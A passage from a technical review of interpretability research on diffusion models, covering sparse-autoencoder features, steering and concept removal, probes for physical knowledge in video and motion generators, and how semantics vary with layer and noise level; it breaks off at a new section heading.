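A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations alone. It turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients s, then reconstructs the vector:

s = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

Each column of W_dec is a feature, a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of s gives its strength. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² while holding most entries of s at zero, either by adding a penalty λ · Σ|sᵢ| or by keeping only the k largest entries. The hope is that representing each vector with few features will give each feature a single meaning, but the loss does not require this.

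Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that produces an image in one to four steps. They generated images from 1.5 million prompts and recorded how four of the U-Net's transformer blocks changed their input. Each block gave a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per image, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 features, of which 160 can be active at each grid position.

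To switch a feature on, they add its direction f to the block's update at chosen positions:

Δh′ = Δh + a · f

A positive value of *a* adds the feature, and a negative value suppresses it. Users can draw a mask to limit the change to one part of the picture.

Models that use classifier-free guidance need an extra precaution, because they run the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference:

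ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + w · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

If a feature shifts both predictions by d, the difference between them doesn't change, so the result moves by d. If it shifts only the prompted prediction, the result moves by 7.5d when w = 7.5. Surkov and colleagues add the feature in the prompted pass and subtract it in the other, which at the same w would move the result by 14d if both passes responded equally.

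Another design question is how to handle sampling over many steps, since the activations change as noise disappears. Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step generation and found that the same features still worked in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL, which takes many more steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi instead train a separate SAE for each timestep, so features have to be matched across timesteps afterwards. *CASL* adds a learned code for the timestep to the activations before encoding them. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for all of a U-Net's attention blocks and timesteps, so researchers can follow the same feature across both.

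### Which features change the picture

Surkov and colleagues measured the effect of features in SDXL Turbo using 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the animal is a pig or a bunny. They generated both images from the same noise and located the animals with a segmentation model. They then ran the bunny prompt again while subtracting features typical of the bunny and adding features typical of the pig.

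A good transfer makes the picture fit the other prompt better (higher CLIP similarity) without changing the original too much (low LPIPS distance). In eight of nine edit types, transferring SAE features gave a better trade-off than transferring individual neurons or the whole activation difference. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved to another part of the picture.

Features from one block in the U-Net's second half mattered most for changing objects and details, and those from the next block for changing colour, material and style. Features from the bottleneck had little effect, which is surprising given the success of h-space edits. But the earlier work mostly used portrait models without text prompts, so the role of the bottleneck may depend on the model.

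### When a concept enters

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, looked at when features appear during generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear formula could predict about two thirds of the variation in bottleneck activations from the activations ten sampling steps earlier. An ordinary SAE trained on the whole sequence therefore spends most of its features on content that carries over. Their method, ReSAE, subtracts the predictable part:

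rᵢ = hᵢ − (Wᵢ · hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

ReSAE learns its features from the first activation and the remainders r from five later timesteps, so each feature mainly describes something new. For 64 percent of its features, at least three fifths of the activity was at a single transition between timesteps, compared with 4 percent of features in an SAE trained on the raw sequence.

One experiment with ReSAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. A classifier then used the ReSAE features that changed to identify at which of four points the switch had occurred. It was right 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the raw-sequence SAE and 25 percent by chance. When the class label was switched at one of three points in a diffusion transformer's generation, ReSAE reached 62 percent with only five features, compared with 54 percent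 for an SAE that takes the timestep as an input.

The features record when a change happened but are less informative about what changed. A classifier given only five features predicted the type of edit no better than chance. Only some individual features had a clear meaning. Yeung and colleagues used a fixed rule to select eight features that act late in generation, and the top images shared an object for only one of them (necklaces on display busts).

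### Good detectors and good controls

*CASL* proposes a way to find a feature for a named concept. It first trains an SAE with 65,536 features on the bottleneck activations of a portrait model. For each attribute, it then learns a linear map from the features to an editing shift, using 1,000 photographs and a CLIP-based loss like Asyrp's. To edit a picture, it keeps only the feature with the largest weight. Because the loss uses CLIP, the objection that CLIP may have supplied the meaning applies here too.

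The researchers measured precision by dividing the average change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute by the average change for other attributes. For smiles, the ratio was 4.47 for CASL and 3.20 for Asyrp. CASL also preserved identity better, scoring 0.57 on a face-recognition measure compared with 0.24 for Asyrp. But each test used only 32 faces, the ratios varied widely between images, and CASL barely beat the best alternative on "big nose" (1.06 to 1.04). The ratio also ignores the direction of a change, so removing a smile would score as well as adding one.

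In *CASL*, the top feature alone distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces 67 percent of the time, and the top 16 together did so 99 percent of the time. Yet editing with more features made the edits less precise. The set that detected smiles best was therefore poor at adding them, presumably because many of its features respond to things that merely accompany smiles.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can mislead for the same reason. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on vision encoders, which do not generate images. They found features that responded to nearly the same regions but had different effects when changed. For example, one feature affected whether a pattern was present and another affected its density. They also gave a language model example images for each feature and asked which of two new pictures would activate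 it more. For bird photographs and DINOv3 features, the model was right 66.3 percent of the time with strongly activating examples and 73.0 percent when it also saw weakly activating ones. Also showing it the effects of changing the feature raised this to 74.8 percent.

### Comparison with simpler methods

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAE features on diffusion transformers. For each feature, D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, encodes them with SigLIP 2 (a network similar to CLIP), and averages the codes. A user can then type "red dress" and retrieve the best-matching feature. D-Scope can also subtract the code for "dress" from the code for "red dress", which stops it from choosing a feature that detects dresses in general.

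The researchers tried this on 1,000 edits of colour, material, pattern and similar properties. They added the chosen feature only within the object's mask and compared the result with two alternatives. The first rewrote the prompt and generated again from the same noise. The second generated both the original and the target picture, then used the full difference between their activations as the direction. The table gives the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity inside the mask, multiplied by 1,000, followed by the LPIPS change outside it. The SAE row uses the same type of SAE throughout.

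| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 / 0.39 | 36.4 / 0.29 | 39.3 / 0.42 |
| Full activation difference | 38.8 / 0.15 | 29.0 / 0.06 | 34.8 / 0.22 |
| One SAE feature | 33.4 / 0.17 | 21.7 / 0.05 | 30.0 / 0.24 |

Changing the prompt usually gives the strongest edit but also changes much more of the surrounding picture. Editing a single feature preserves more of the surroundings. It achieves 75 to 86 percent of the effect of the full activation difference and does not require generating the target picture first. However, it is not clearly more precise than the full difference, which had a stronger effect on all three models and changed the surroundings by a similar amount.

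These scores are probably too high, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each edit and kept the highest score, and because they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. Their main comparison doesn't include random features, some of which could also score above zero under this procedure. Stronger edits also aren't always better. In one example, doubling the strength didn't make the dress any redder by their measure but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

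Yeung and colleagues compared SAEs more directly with a simple direction, the difference between mean activations, in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They reused the 296 prompt pairs from the SDXL Turbo study, tried several strengths for each method, and interpolated between the results to compare the methods at the same average change to the picture. At an LPIPS distance of 0.25, CLIP similarity to the target prompt rose by 0.34 with ReSAE, 0.32 with the simple direction, and 0.20 to 0.39 with the other SAE designs. The uncertainty range for ReSAE's score alone was 0.20 to 0.49, so the test gives no good reason to prefer an SAE for steering.

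Surkov and colleagues found an advantage for SAEs, but they also called direct steering "highly effective", and their SAE results approached those of direct steering as they transferred more features. The two studies used different models and blocks. Yeung and colleagues steered at the bottleneck, which was the least effective place to steer in SDXL Turbo. SAEs may therefore help most when a user wants to transfer only part of an object's appearance, or has no target picture to calculate a difference from.

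The causal evidence is stronger for directions in general than for the particular features an SAE finds. Several methods can push activations along a direction and produce the expected change in the image. It is much less certain that a given SAE's dictionary contains the units the denoiser itself uses.

It is also uncertain whether training the same SAE again would produce the same features. Yeung and colleagues trained one SAE for each design, and each of the 150 SAEs in the D-Scope study used a different combination of model, layer and training method. Neither study can therefore distinguish a stable feature of the denoiser from an accident of one training run. The D-Scope results do show that training choices matter a great deal. One SAE reproduced 99.97 percent of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5 percent of its features, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee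 a useful dictionary. For two of the three types of SAE, subtracting the average activation before training multiplied the number of searchable features by 1.8 to 4.4.

### Removing unwanted concepts

If a feature helps to produce an object, suppressing it should remove the object. SAeUron, a 2025 method by Cywiński and Deja, ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in pictures of the concept to be removed than in other pictures. It then tries different numbers of features and removal strengths on generated images. *SharedSAE* extends this idea to objects, nudity and artistic styles with one localised set of features.

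Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared SAeUron with a cheaper method on SDXL Turbo. ESSI uses segmentation masks to separate the concept from its background and looks for the smallest set of features that can still detect it. To remove the concept, it changes each selected coefficient sᵢ to

s̃ᵢ = γ · mᵢ · sᵢ

where mᵢ is the feature's average activation in pictures of the concept and γ is zero or negative. If mᵢ is 0.3 and γ is −10, the coefficient becomes −3sᵢ, so the edit pushes against the feature as well as switching it off. Only the change W_dec(s − s̃) is subtracted from the block's output, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the picture.

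The test covered 20 objects in 50 artistic styles. Baker removed one object at a time, regenerated all 1,000 pictures, and used classifiers to check whether the object was gone and whether everything else was still recognisable. "Searched" means the strength came from trying several values on generated images, and "automatic" means it came from a probe on stored activations.

| Method and strength | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
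|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, searched | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| SAeUron, automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ESSI, searched | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| *CASL* at the bottleneck, searched | 25.4% | 73.8% | 72.0% |

SAeUron removed the most objects, and ESSI did slightly less unintended damage. SAeUron's search for both features and strength took about 9,000 times as many calculations as finding ESSI's features alone. Adding a search for a good strength on generated images raises ESSI's total to about an eighth of SAeUron's. The results that relied on a search may look slightly better than they should because the search used the same 50 styles as the test.

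The automatic strengths did worse. They were set so that a probe at the edited block would detect the concept in no more than 5 percent of the patches where it had detected it before, but the classifier still recognised the target object in about 30 percent of the finished pictures. Baker notes that later blocks and the text prompt can restore a concept, so removing its trace at one block doesn't remove it from the generation process.

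Baker also used the same features to add objects. At the strength chosen by search, ESSI changed the classifier's score for the intended object 2.64 times as much as its average score for the other objects, and SAeUron's ratio was 2.48. Features that can both add and remove objects are better evidence of a causal role than features that can only remove them, because many kinds of damage can make an object unrecognisable.

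CASL's ratio was 0.63 at the bottleneck, so it changed the intended object's score less than the others. When used to remove objects, it did about as well overall as leaving the pictures unchanged. CASL's own tests used models of faces, churches and animals, whereas Baker's used a text-to-image model and 20 kinds of object. Baker tried many settings and found none that worked well, so CASL's precise control over portraits did not carry over to Baker's tests.

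## Whether the activations hold knowledge that the output does not show

Video generators often produce clips with implausible collisions or inconsistent gravity. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that these models "know more than they show", because their activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones. How much extra knowledge the activations seem to hold depends heavily on what researchers compare them with, as it does for Chen and colleagues' probes for objects in Stable Diffusion.

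### Possible and impossible videos

Esmati and colleagues used IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair possible videos with impossible ones. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through another object. To get activations for these videos, they inverted each one back to noise. In a flow-matching model, an inversion step from noise level σ to a higher level σ′ is

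x(σ′) = x(σ) + (σ′ − σ) · v(x(σ), σ)

An exact reversal would need the velocity at the noisier point, which is not yet known, so each step adds a small error. The total error with 100 steps is roughly a fifth of the error with 20.

Esmati and colleagues averaged each transformer block's activations over all positions and trained linear probes on the averages to classify the videos. At a noise level halfway to pure noise, probes on WAN-1.3B, a small version of the generator Wan, were right 81.27 percent of the time, compared with 71.36 percent for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a self-supervised video encoder. Probes on the clean VAE latent scored 50 percent, which is chance, so the researchers concluded that the denoiser constructs the physical signal itself.

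The advantage over V-JEPA 2 did not extend to IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model scored between about 55 and 68 percent on it, and the diffusion models did roughly as well as the encoders.

The results also depended on how accurate the inversion was. With 20 inversion steps instead of 100, probe accuracy for WAN-1.3B fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality. A more accurate 20-step solver restored some of the lost probe accuracy. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical signal is tied to the exact path between noise and video, and that a coarse inversion departs from this path.

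To test which blocks mattered most for generation, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video, then inverted the result and measured how far the probes' plausibility score fell. In WAN-1.3B, disturbing blocks 3 to 5 lowered the score most, although the probes read plausibility best from block 22 of 30. This may be because noise in an early block spreads through all the later ones, so the damage need not be specific to physics.

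The evidence that the activations hold knowledge the output does not show is indirect. The researchers tested the probes on videos they supplied, while most of the evidence that video models break physical laws comes from other studies of generated videos. A model could represent a supplied video accurately and still generate videos that break physical laws.

### Speed, direction and gravity

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for specific physical quantities rather than a yes-or-no judgement of plausibility. They used a simulator to make 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball flying through the air. For large versions of three generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, they added random noise to each video's latent, passed it through the model once, and fitted linear probes to the activations. All three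 generators also receive the clean first frame.

Their measure is R², the share of variation a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the R² for gravity was 0.92 in Wan, 0.90 in CogVideoX and 0.61 in Open-Sora. The same kind of probe on the models' input scored only 0.2 to 0.3.

These probes read the average activation in a small disk around the ball, about 1 or 2 percent of all tokens. Averaging over the whole video instead reduced Wan's score to 0.13. The probes could also read gravity from the ball's tokens at a single moment (0.41 to 0.81). Since acceleration can't be measured from one frame, the transformer must gather information from several frames and store it in the ball's tokens.

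It is less clear that this information was missing from the input. If a ball has heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ at equal intervals Δ, its gravity is

g = (2y₂ − y₁ − y₃) / Δ²

so anyone who can track the ball in the clean video can calculate it. Averaging the latent around the ball discards the ball's position, which is exactly what this calculation needs. The low score for the input may therefore reflect the probe more than the input.

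Recovering gravity from the activations also doesn't show that the model has learned how things fall. The simulated gravity ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², less than 3 percent of Earth's, to keep the ball in the air. A probe that recovers these values measures the curve of a particular path. Kneifl and colleagues accept that their probes read physical states and do not test whether the model represents the laws connecting them.

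The researchers did show that the probes were not tied to one scene. They changed the floor, the camera angle, or the number of balls, or replaced the ball with a soda can, then used ten videos from the new scene to rescale the probe's output. The median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only about 0.30 for Open-Sora. Without rescaling, 26 of 57 tests gave a negative R², which is worse than always guessing the average.

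Kneifl and colleagues also changed the activations during generation. They used starting noises that normally produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's "right" direction. This reversed the ball more often than a prompt asking for it to roll right. The prompt worked 30 percent of the time in Wan and at most 4 percent in the other two models. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball. So the models do use the probe's direction, at least early in generation. The researchers could not steer other quantities, such as gravity, and applying a single vector to every token didn't work even for rolling direction.

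### Choosing among unfinished videos

If activations reveal bad physics early, a system could abandon poor videos before finishing them. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) tested this with videos from several generators, using people's ratings of each video's physical common sense. The study added random noise to the videos and probed the activations of CogVideoX-2B. The signal was weak. For videos from a single generator, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, and probes trained on one generator's videos barely beat chance on another's (0.54 on average). Probing the activations instead of the noisy VAE latent raised the AUROC by at most 0.10 across all the videos together, but by about 0.19 for videos from one generator, LaVie.

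Esmati and colleagues point out that adding random noise takes a video off the sampler's path, and they found that the signal depends on staying close to that path. But Kneifl and colleagues also added random noise, and their scores were very high. The results may therefore differ more because of the tasks than the noise, since a simulator gives exact values for a ball's speed, while people's ratings of varied videos are much less precise.

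Tang and colleagues then trained a small network on the activations and used it to choose among four unfinished videos, dropping two at timestep 600 and one more at timestep 400. Generating a video this way took 490 seconds, compared with 778 for finishing all four before using the network to choose, and both methods scored 0.515 on a physics benchmark. Choosing at random scored 0.490, so using the activations raised the score by only 0.025.

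The result looks more impressive next to the 0.370 that Tang and colleagues list for the model alone. They attribute most of this gap to generating several candidates, but picking one of four at random should score no better on average than generating one. Differences in the setup are a more likely explanation, since the 0.370 came from the benchmark's developers.

For the larger CogVideoX-5B, choosing among candidates improved the score by only 0.002, but using the network's gradient to push the unfinished videos towards higher ratings raised it from 0.363 to 0.496. On Wan, the same guidance gave no improvement over selection.

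### How the probe affects the ranking

All these comparisons depend on how powerful the probe is. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA encoders, which predict hidden parts of a video in their own representation space, with VideoMAE encoders, which reconstruct hidden pixels, and LTX-Video, a diffusion model. The study used three types of probe on frozen activations. A linear probe and a small neural network (MLP) each received the average over all tokens. An attentive probe received the separate tokens and could combine information across positions and frames.

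On IntPhys 2, a scene with two possible and two impossible videos counted as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. On Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), the probe had to classify both of two very similar videos correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time on the first test and 25 percent on the second. The table gives percentages for the best layer:

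| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, MLP | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

LTX-Video outperformed both encoders on both tests with linear probes, but came last on both with attentive probes. Physical information is relatively easy to read from LTX-Video's averaged tokens, but a stronger probe can extract more from the encoders' separate tokens.

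This affects how to interpret Esmati and colleagues' result, because they used only linear probes on averaged activations. More than half of the MVP pairs that Punzo and colleagues used came from InfLevel, one of the benchmarks on which Wan beat V-JEPA 2. Wan's lead may therefore depend on the probe. Punzo and colleagues did not test Wan, but they did test LTX-Video at the same 2-billion-parameter size that Esmati and colleagues used. With attentive probes, it scored significantly below several of the encoders.

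A strong probe might also learn the task by itself. Punzo and colleagues checked this by shuffling the training labels, and the attentive probes' scores fell below 20 percent on both benchmarks. The smaller differences on IntPhys 2 are still unreliable because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's attentive score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

### Comparing the activations with the model's own estimate

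Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden physical knowledge in models that generate human movement from text, and found very little. The main argument starts from how a diffusion model works. At each step, the model computes its clean-sample estimate x̂₀ from the activations a of any given layer, together with the noisy input xₜ. If y is a physical property of the finished motion, then

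I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; a, xₜ)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. (Some models also feed the text into every layer, in which case it belongs on the right-hand side too.) Calculation can't add information, so the estimate never contains more about the outcome than the activations and input do.

In this sense, a diffusion model always "knows" at least as much as it shows. A probe on the activations may beat one on the estimate simply because the activations hold the same information in a more convenient form. Ghorbani therefore asks what a layer adds to the estimate:

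gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate)

The two readouts must be equally flexible and well tuned. If the gain is zero, the layer adds nothing that these readouts can use.

Motion models suit this test because they output a body pose for every frame, from which researchers can calculate the physics directly. Take balance, which depends on where a person's centre of mass is heading:

X = c + v/√(g/h)

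Here c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal velocity, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a person walking at 1.2 metres per second with a centre of mass 1 metre high, X is about 38 centimetres ahead of c. The balance score is the distance from X to the edge of the area under the feet. The pose sequence determines this distance, but a linear probe can't calculate it exactly.

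Ghorbani tested two versions of the motion model MDM and a second model, MotionDiffuse, recording each as it generated 3,000 motions. The usual comparison suggested that the activations held knowledge the output did not show. A fifth of the way through generation with the 50-step MDM, a linear probe on the best layer's activations predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. A linear probe on the model's current estimate of the motion scored 0.72, and calculating balance directly from the estimated pose scored 0.78.

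The gap disappeared when Ghorbani tuned every readout on separate prompts, allowed nonlinear ones, and gave the estimate's readout the physical quantities calculated from the pose. These are the results for the 50-step MDM at the same point:

| Property of the finished motion | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Whether the feet are off the ground (AUROC) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
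| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 |

For balance and flight, no single layer in any model raised R² by more than about 0.01. To check that the test could detect a small gain, Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the layer's activations that should have raised R² by 0.005. For balance, the test measured a gain of 0.013, so it would probably have found a real gain of similar size.

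The downward acceleration of the body during jumps is the exception. Ghorbani measured it by fitting a curve to the height of the centre of mass while the body was in the air. Early in generation, using the layers' activations raised the R² by about 0.08 in both MDM versions. For the 50-step version, this gain remained when Ghorbani compared only motions from the same prompt or gave the readout the prompt. It fell to 0.04 by 40 percent of the way through and below 0.02 by 60 percent. It has to disappear by the end, because the last estimate determines the finished motion. In MotionDiffuse the gain was 0.025, and one repeat of the analysis found none.

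So MDM's activations briefly contain usable information about jumps that its estimate doesn't yet show. But even with the layer included, the readout explained less than half of the variation in fall rate, although measurement noise was low enough for it to explain at least 81%.

The amount of training data can also reverse a comparison. The tuned readout of the layer scored 0.62 for balance when trained on 25 prompts and 0.86 when trained on 200, while calculating balance directly scored 0.78. Probing studies of video often have similarly little data. For example, the IntPhys development set has 360 labelled videos.

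### Whether the physics was missing from the input

Ghorbani also re-examined the claim that Wan's VAE latent contains no signal of physical plausibility. The claim was based on a linear probe that performed at chance on a latent averaged over time and space. This average can't distinguish two videos with the same frames in a different order, so it is poorly suited to detecting an object that suddenly vanishes.

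Keeping the order of the frames was not enough by itself. Ghorbani divided each frame of the latent into a 4 × 4 grid and kept the average of each cell at every moment, but linear probes still scored at most 55 percent at picking the possible video from a pair. What helped was taking the absolute change in each cell from one moment to the next:

change = |z(t + 1) − z(t)|

With these changes as input, a linear probe chose correctly 77.9 percent of the time.

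The absolute value may matter because an impossible event can change a cell's value in either direction. Suppose the value is 1 when an object is present and 0 otherwise. The change is −1 if the object vanishes and +1 if it appears from nowhere. A linear probe on the signed change that raises the "impossible" score for one must lower it for the other, whereas the absolute change is 1 in both cases. The probe must still learn which changes matter, because choosing the video with the largest change worked no better than chance.

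This calculation uses only the clean latent and no denoiser, so the signal must already be in that latent. When researchers invert a video, the denoiser's activations depend only on the clean latent and the prompt, so they can't contain information beyond what these two hold about whether the event was possible. The denoiser makes the information easier to read, which is useful but weaker than constructing physical knowledge that the input lacks.

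The denoiser may still contribute a lot in this way. The 77.9 percent score is for choosing between two matching videos, which is easier than judging each one alone. On single videos, Ghorbani's method scored only 61.8 percent on IntPhys, well below the 81.27 percent that Esmati and colleagues reported for Wan's activations across IntPhys and InfLevel.

### What carries over to video models

Ghorbani's argument about information also applies to video models, which compute their estimates from their activations in the same way, but the measured gains may not carry over. MDM has eight layers, and its output describes each pose with 263 numbers, including joint positions and foot contacts. A video model's estimate describes pixels, so a readout would have to find and track each object before calculating any physical quantity. The activations could therefore have a larger practical advantage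 in video, even if the estimate contains the same information.

Another difference between the studies is that Ghorbani predicted the physics of motions that the model was still generating, whereas Esmati and Kneifl and their colleagues read the physics of existing videos. To test the claim about hidden knowledge properly, researchers would have to record a video model's activations while it generates, measure something like an object's fall rate in the finished video, and compare the activations with the model's estimate at each step. Ghorbani leaves this for future work. The fall rate is a promising quantity to test because it was the exception in MDM and is closely related to gravity, which Kneifl and colleagues could read well.

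Ghorbani recommends five checks for studies of this kind:

1. Read the clean-sample estimate with the same type of probe as the activations, tune both equally well, and report what each layer adds. Plant an artificial signal to confirm that the test can detect a small gain.
2. Compare examples that share a prompt or scene, so that recognising the prompt isn't enough, and report how the results change with the amount of training data.
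3. Try simple transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
4. Check what makes the measured property vary. In Ghorbani's main data, at least three quarters of the frames with a gravity measurement came from bodies that floated without falling, so a probe could score well just by separating floating from falling.
5. When using activations to stop bad samples early, compare them with a decoded preview of the estimate and with a perfect detector.

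The last check shows that early stopping may save little computation. When the 50-step MDM's estimate showed a floating body a fifth of the way through sampling, the finished motion also floated 80 percent of the time. Stopping those samples saved 3 to 7 percent of the computation compared with finishing every motion and discarding the bad ones, and a probe on the activations did no better overall. Even a perfect detector would have saved at most 15 percent, because most motions didn't float. Tang and colleagues saved more, 37 percent, because their method always starts four videos and keeps one, but they didn't test whether previewing the estimate would choose just as well.

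## Which layers and noise levels carry the semantics, and why

The most useful activations for semantics are usually at middle depths of the denoiser and at low to moderate noise levels, but the best choice depends on the task. Kwon and colleagues edited pictures at the U-Net bottleneck, Yu and colleagues got their best class predictions from layer 20 of 28 in SiT, and King and colleagues used a block about three-quarters of the way through Veo 3. Activations also change with the timestep, so a transformer with 28 blocks and 1,000 timesteps has 28,000 sets of activations that could serve as the latent space.

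### Comparing layers and timesteps

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared layers and timesteps in four frozen diffusion models. They gave each model a photograph with an empty prompt, took the activations from one layer at one timestep, and trained a small convolutional classifier on them. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Higher timesteps mean more noise.

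| Model | Layer | Timestep 25 | Timestep 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Bottleneck | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Second block after the bottleneck | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | Bottleneck | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | Second block after the bottleneck | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepFloyd IF (U-Net on pixels) | Bottleneck | 61.2 | 54.1 |
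| DeepFloyd IF (U-Net on pixels) | Second block after the bottleneck | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| DiT (transformer) | Block 10 | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| DiT (transformer) | Block 14 | 88.6 | 83.0 |

The bottleneck, where h-space edits work well on portraits, was a poor layer for telling breeds apart. Accuracy was 19 to 28 points higher two blocks later, then dropped sharply in the blocks after that in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that the last layers are more closely tied to reconstructing pixels.

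Caltech-101 contains more distinct objects, such as elephants and sailing ships. On this dataset, the bottleneck's performance was much closer to the second block's, and the best timestep was around 200 instead of 25. The higher timestep makes sense because a breed may depend on fine markings that even faint noise hides, while the outline of a ship survives much more noise.

Kim and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. For each feature, they took the ten pictures that activated it most and measured how much their class labels varied. The bottleneck had the least variation for Caltech-101 and ImageNet, and the second block had the least for pets. They measured variation as the standard deviation of the class numbers, which are arbitrary, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 gets a better score than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. The pet scores also ranged only from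 8.6 to 9.9 across layers, while ten pictures drawn at random would score about 10. The classifier results are therefore more reliable.

The best noise level depends on the task. *CleanDIFT* (Stracke, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) lists the best timesteps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 as about 100 for segmentation, 261 for matching the same part across two objects, and 299 for estimating depth.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls with noise

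Noise removes information, so it is surprising that adding some can improve the features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain this with a simplified model of images. Each class has a few directions of its own in which its pictures vary a lot. Its pictures also vary slightly in the other classes' directions, which represents details such as the background. A picture from class k is

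x₀ = Uₖ a + δ Ũₖ e

where Uₖ contains the class's own directions, Ũₖ contains the other classes' directions, a and e are random normal values, and δ is small. The noisy picture is x₀ + σε, so σ is the noise level.

The best possible denoiser shrinks each part of the noisy picture according to how much that part normally varies. It multiplies the class's own directions by 1/(1 + σ²) and the others by δ²/(δ² + σ²). The second factor falls much faster as the noise σ grows, so irrelevant detail disappears first. But the denoiser isn't given the class, so it has to average over the possible classes.

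As an example, suppose every picture consists of just two numbers. In pictures of cats, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. In pictures of dogs, it is the other way round. If w is the probability that a noisy picture shows a cat, the best denoiser multiplies the first number by

w/(1 + σ²) + (1 − w) · 0.04/(0.04 + σ²)

and the second by the same expression with w and 1 − w swapped. For a typical cat picture, where the square of each noisy number equals its average, the results are:

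| Noise level σ | Probability of "cat" | Multiplier for the first number | Multiplier for the second number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

At low noise, the class is obvious, but the denoiser keeps nearly all the irrelevant detail. At σ = 0.4, it removes most of that detail and can still usually identify the class. At high noise, it can no longer distinguish cats from dogs, so it treats both numbers alike and the ratio falls. This fall is due entirely to uncertainty about the class, because the ratio would keep rising, to about 20 at σ = 2, if the denoiser were given the label "cat".

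Li, Zhang and colleagues generalise this to K classes. They measure the quality of the features by a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy in the correct class's directions divided by the energy elsewhere, and derive the approximation

SNR ≈ C/(K − 1) · [(1 + (σ²/δ²) · h(w₊)) / (1 + (σ²/δ²) · h(w₋))]²

with h(w) = (1 − δ²)w + δ². Here w₊ is the average probability given to the correct class, w₋ is the average given to each wrong class, and C falls with noise but has little effect on the overall shape. With the probabilities from the example, the fraction in square brackets equals the last column of the table.

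The proofs cover the form of the best denoiser and this approximation, but they assume equally common classes with perpendicular directions and use a network much simpler than a real U-Net. The evidence for real images is experimental. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the measured SNR and the accuracy of linear probes rose and then fell together as noise increased. On two face datasets, segmentation scores had a similar peak but varied by only about three points. The theory doesn't explain why middle layers work best, because its network has only one layer of features.

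### Memorising and generalising

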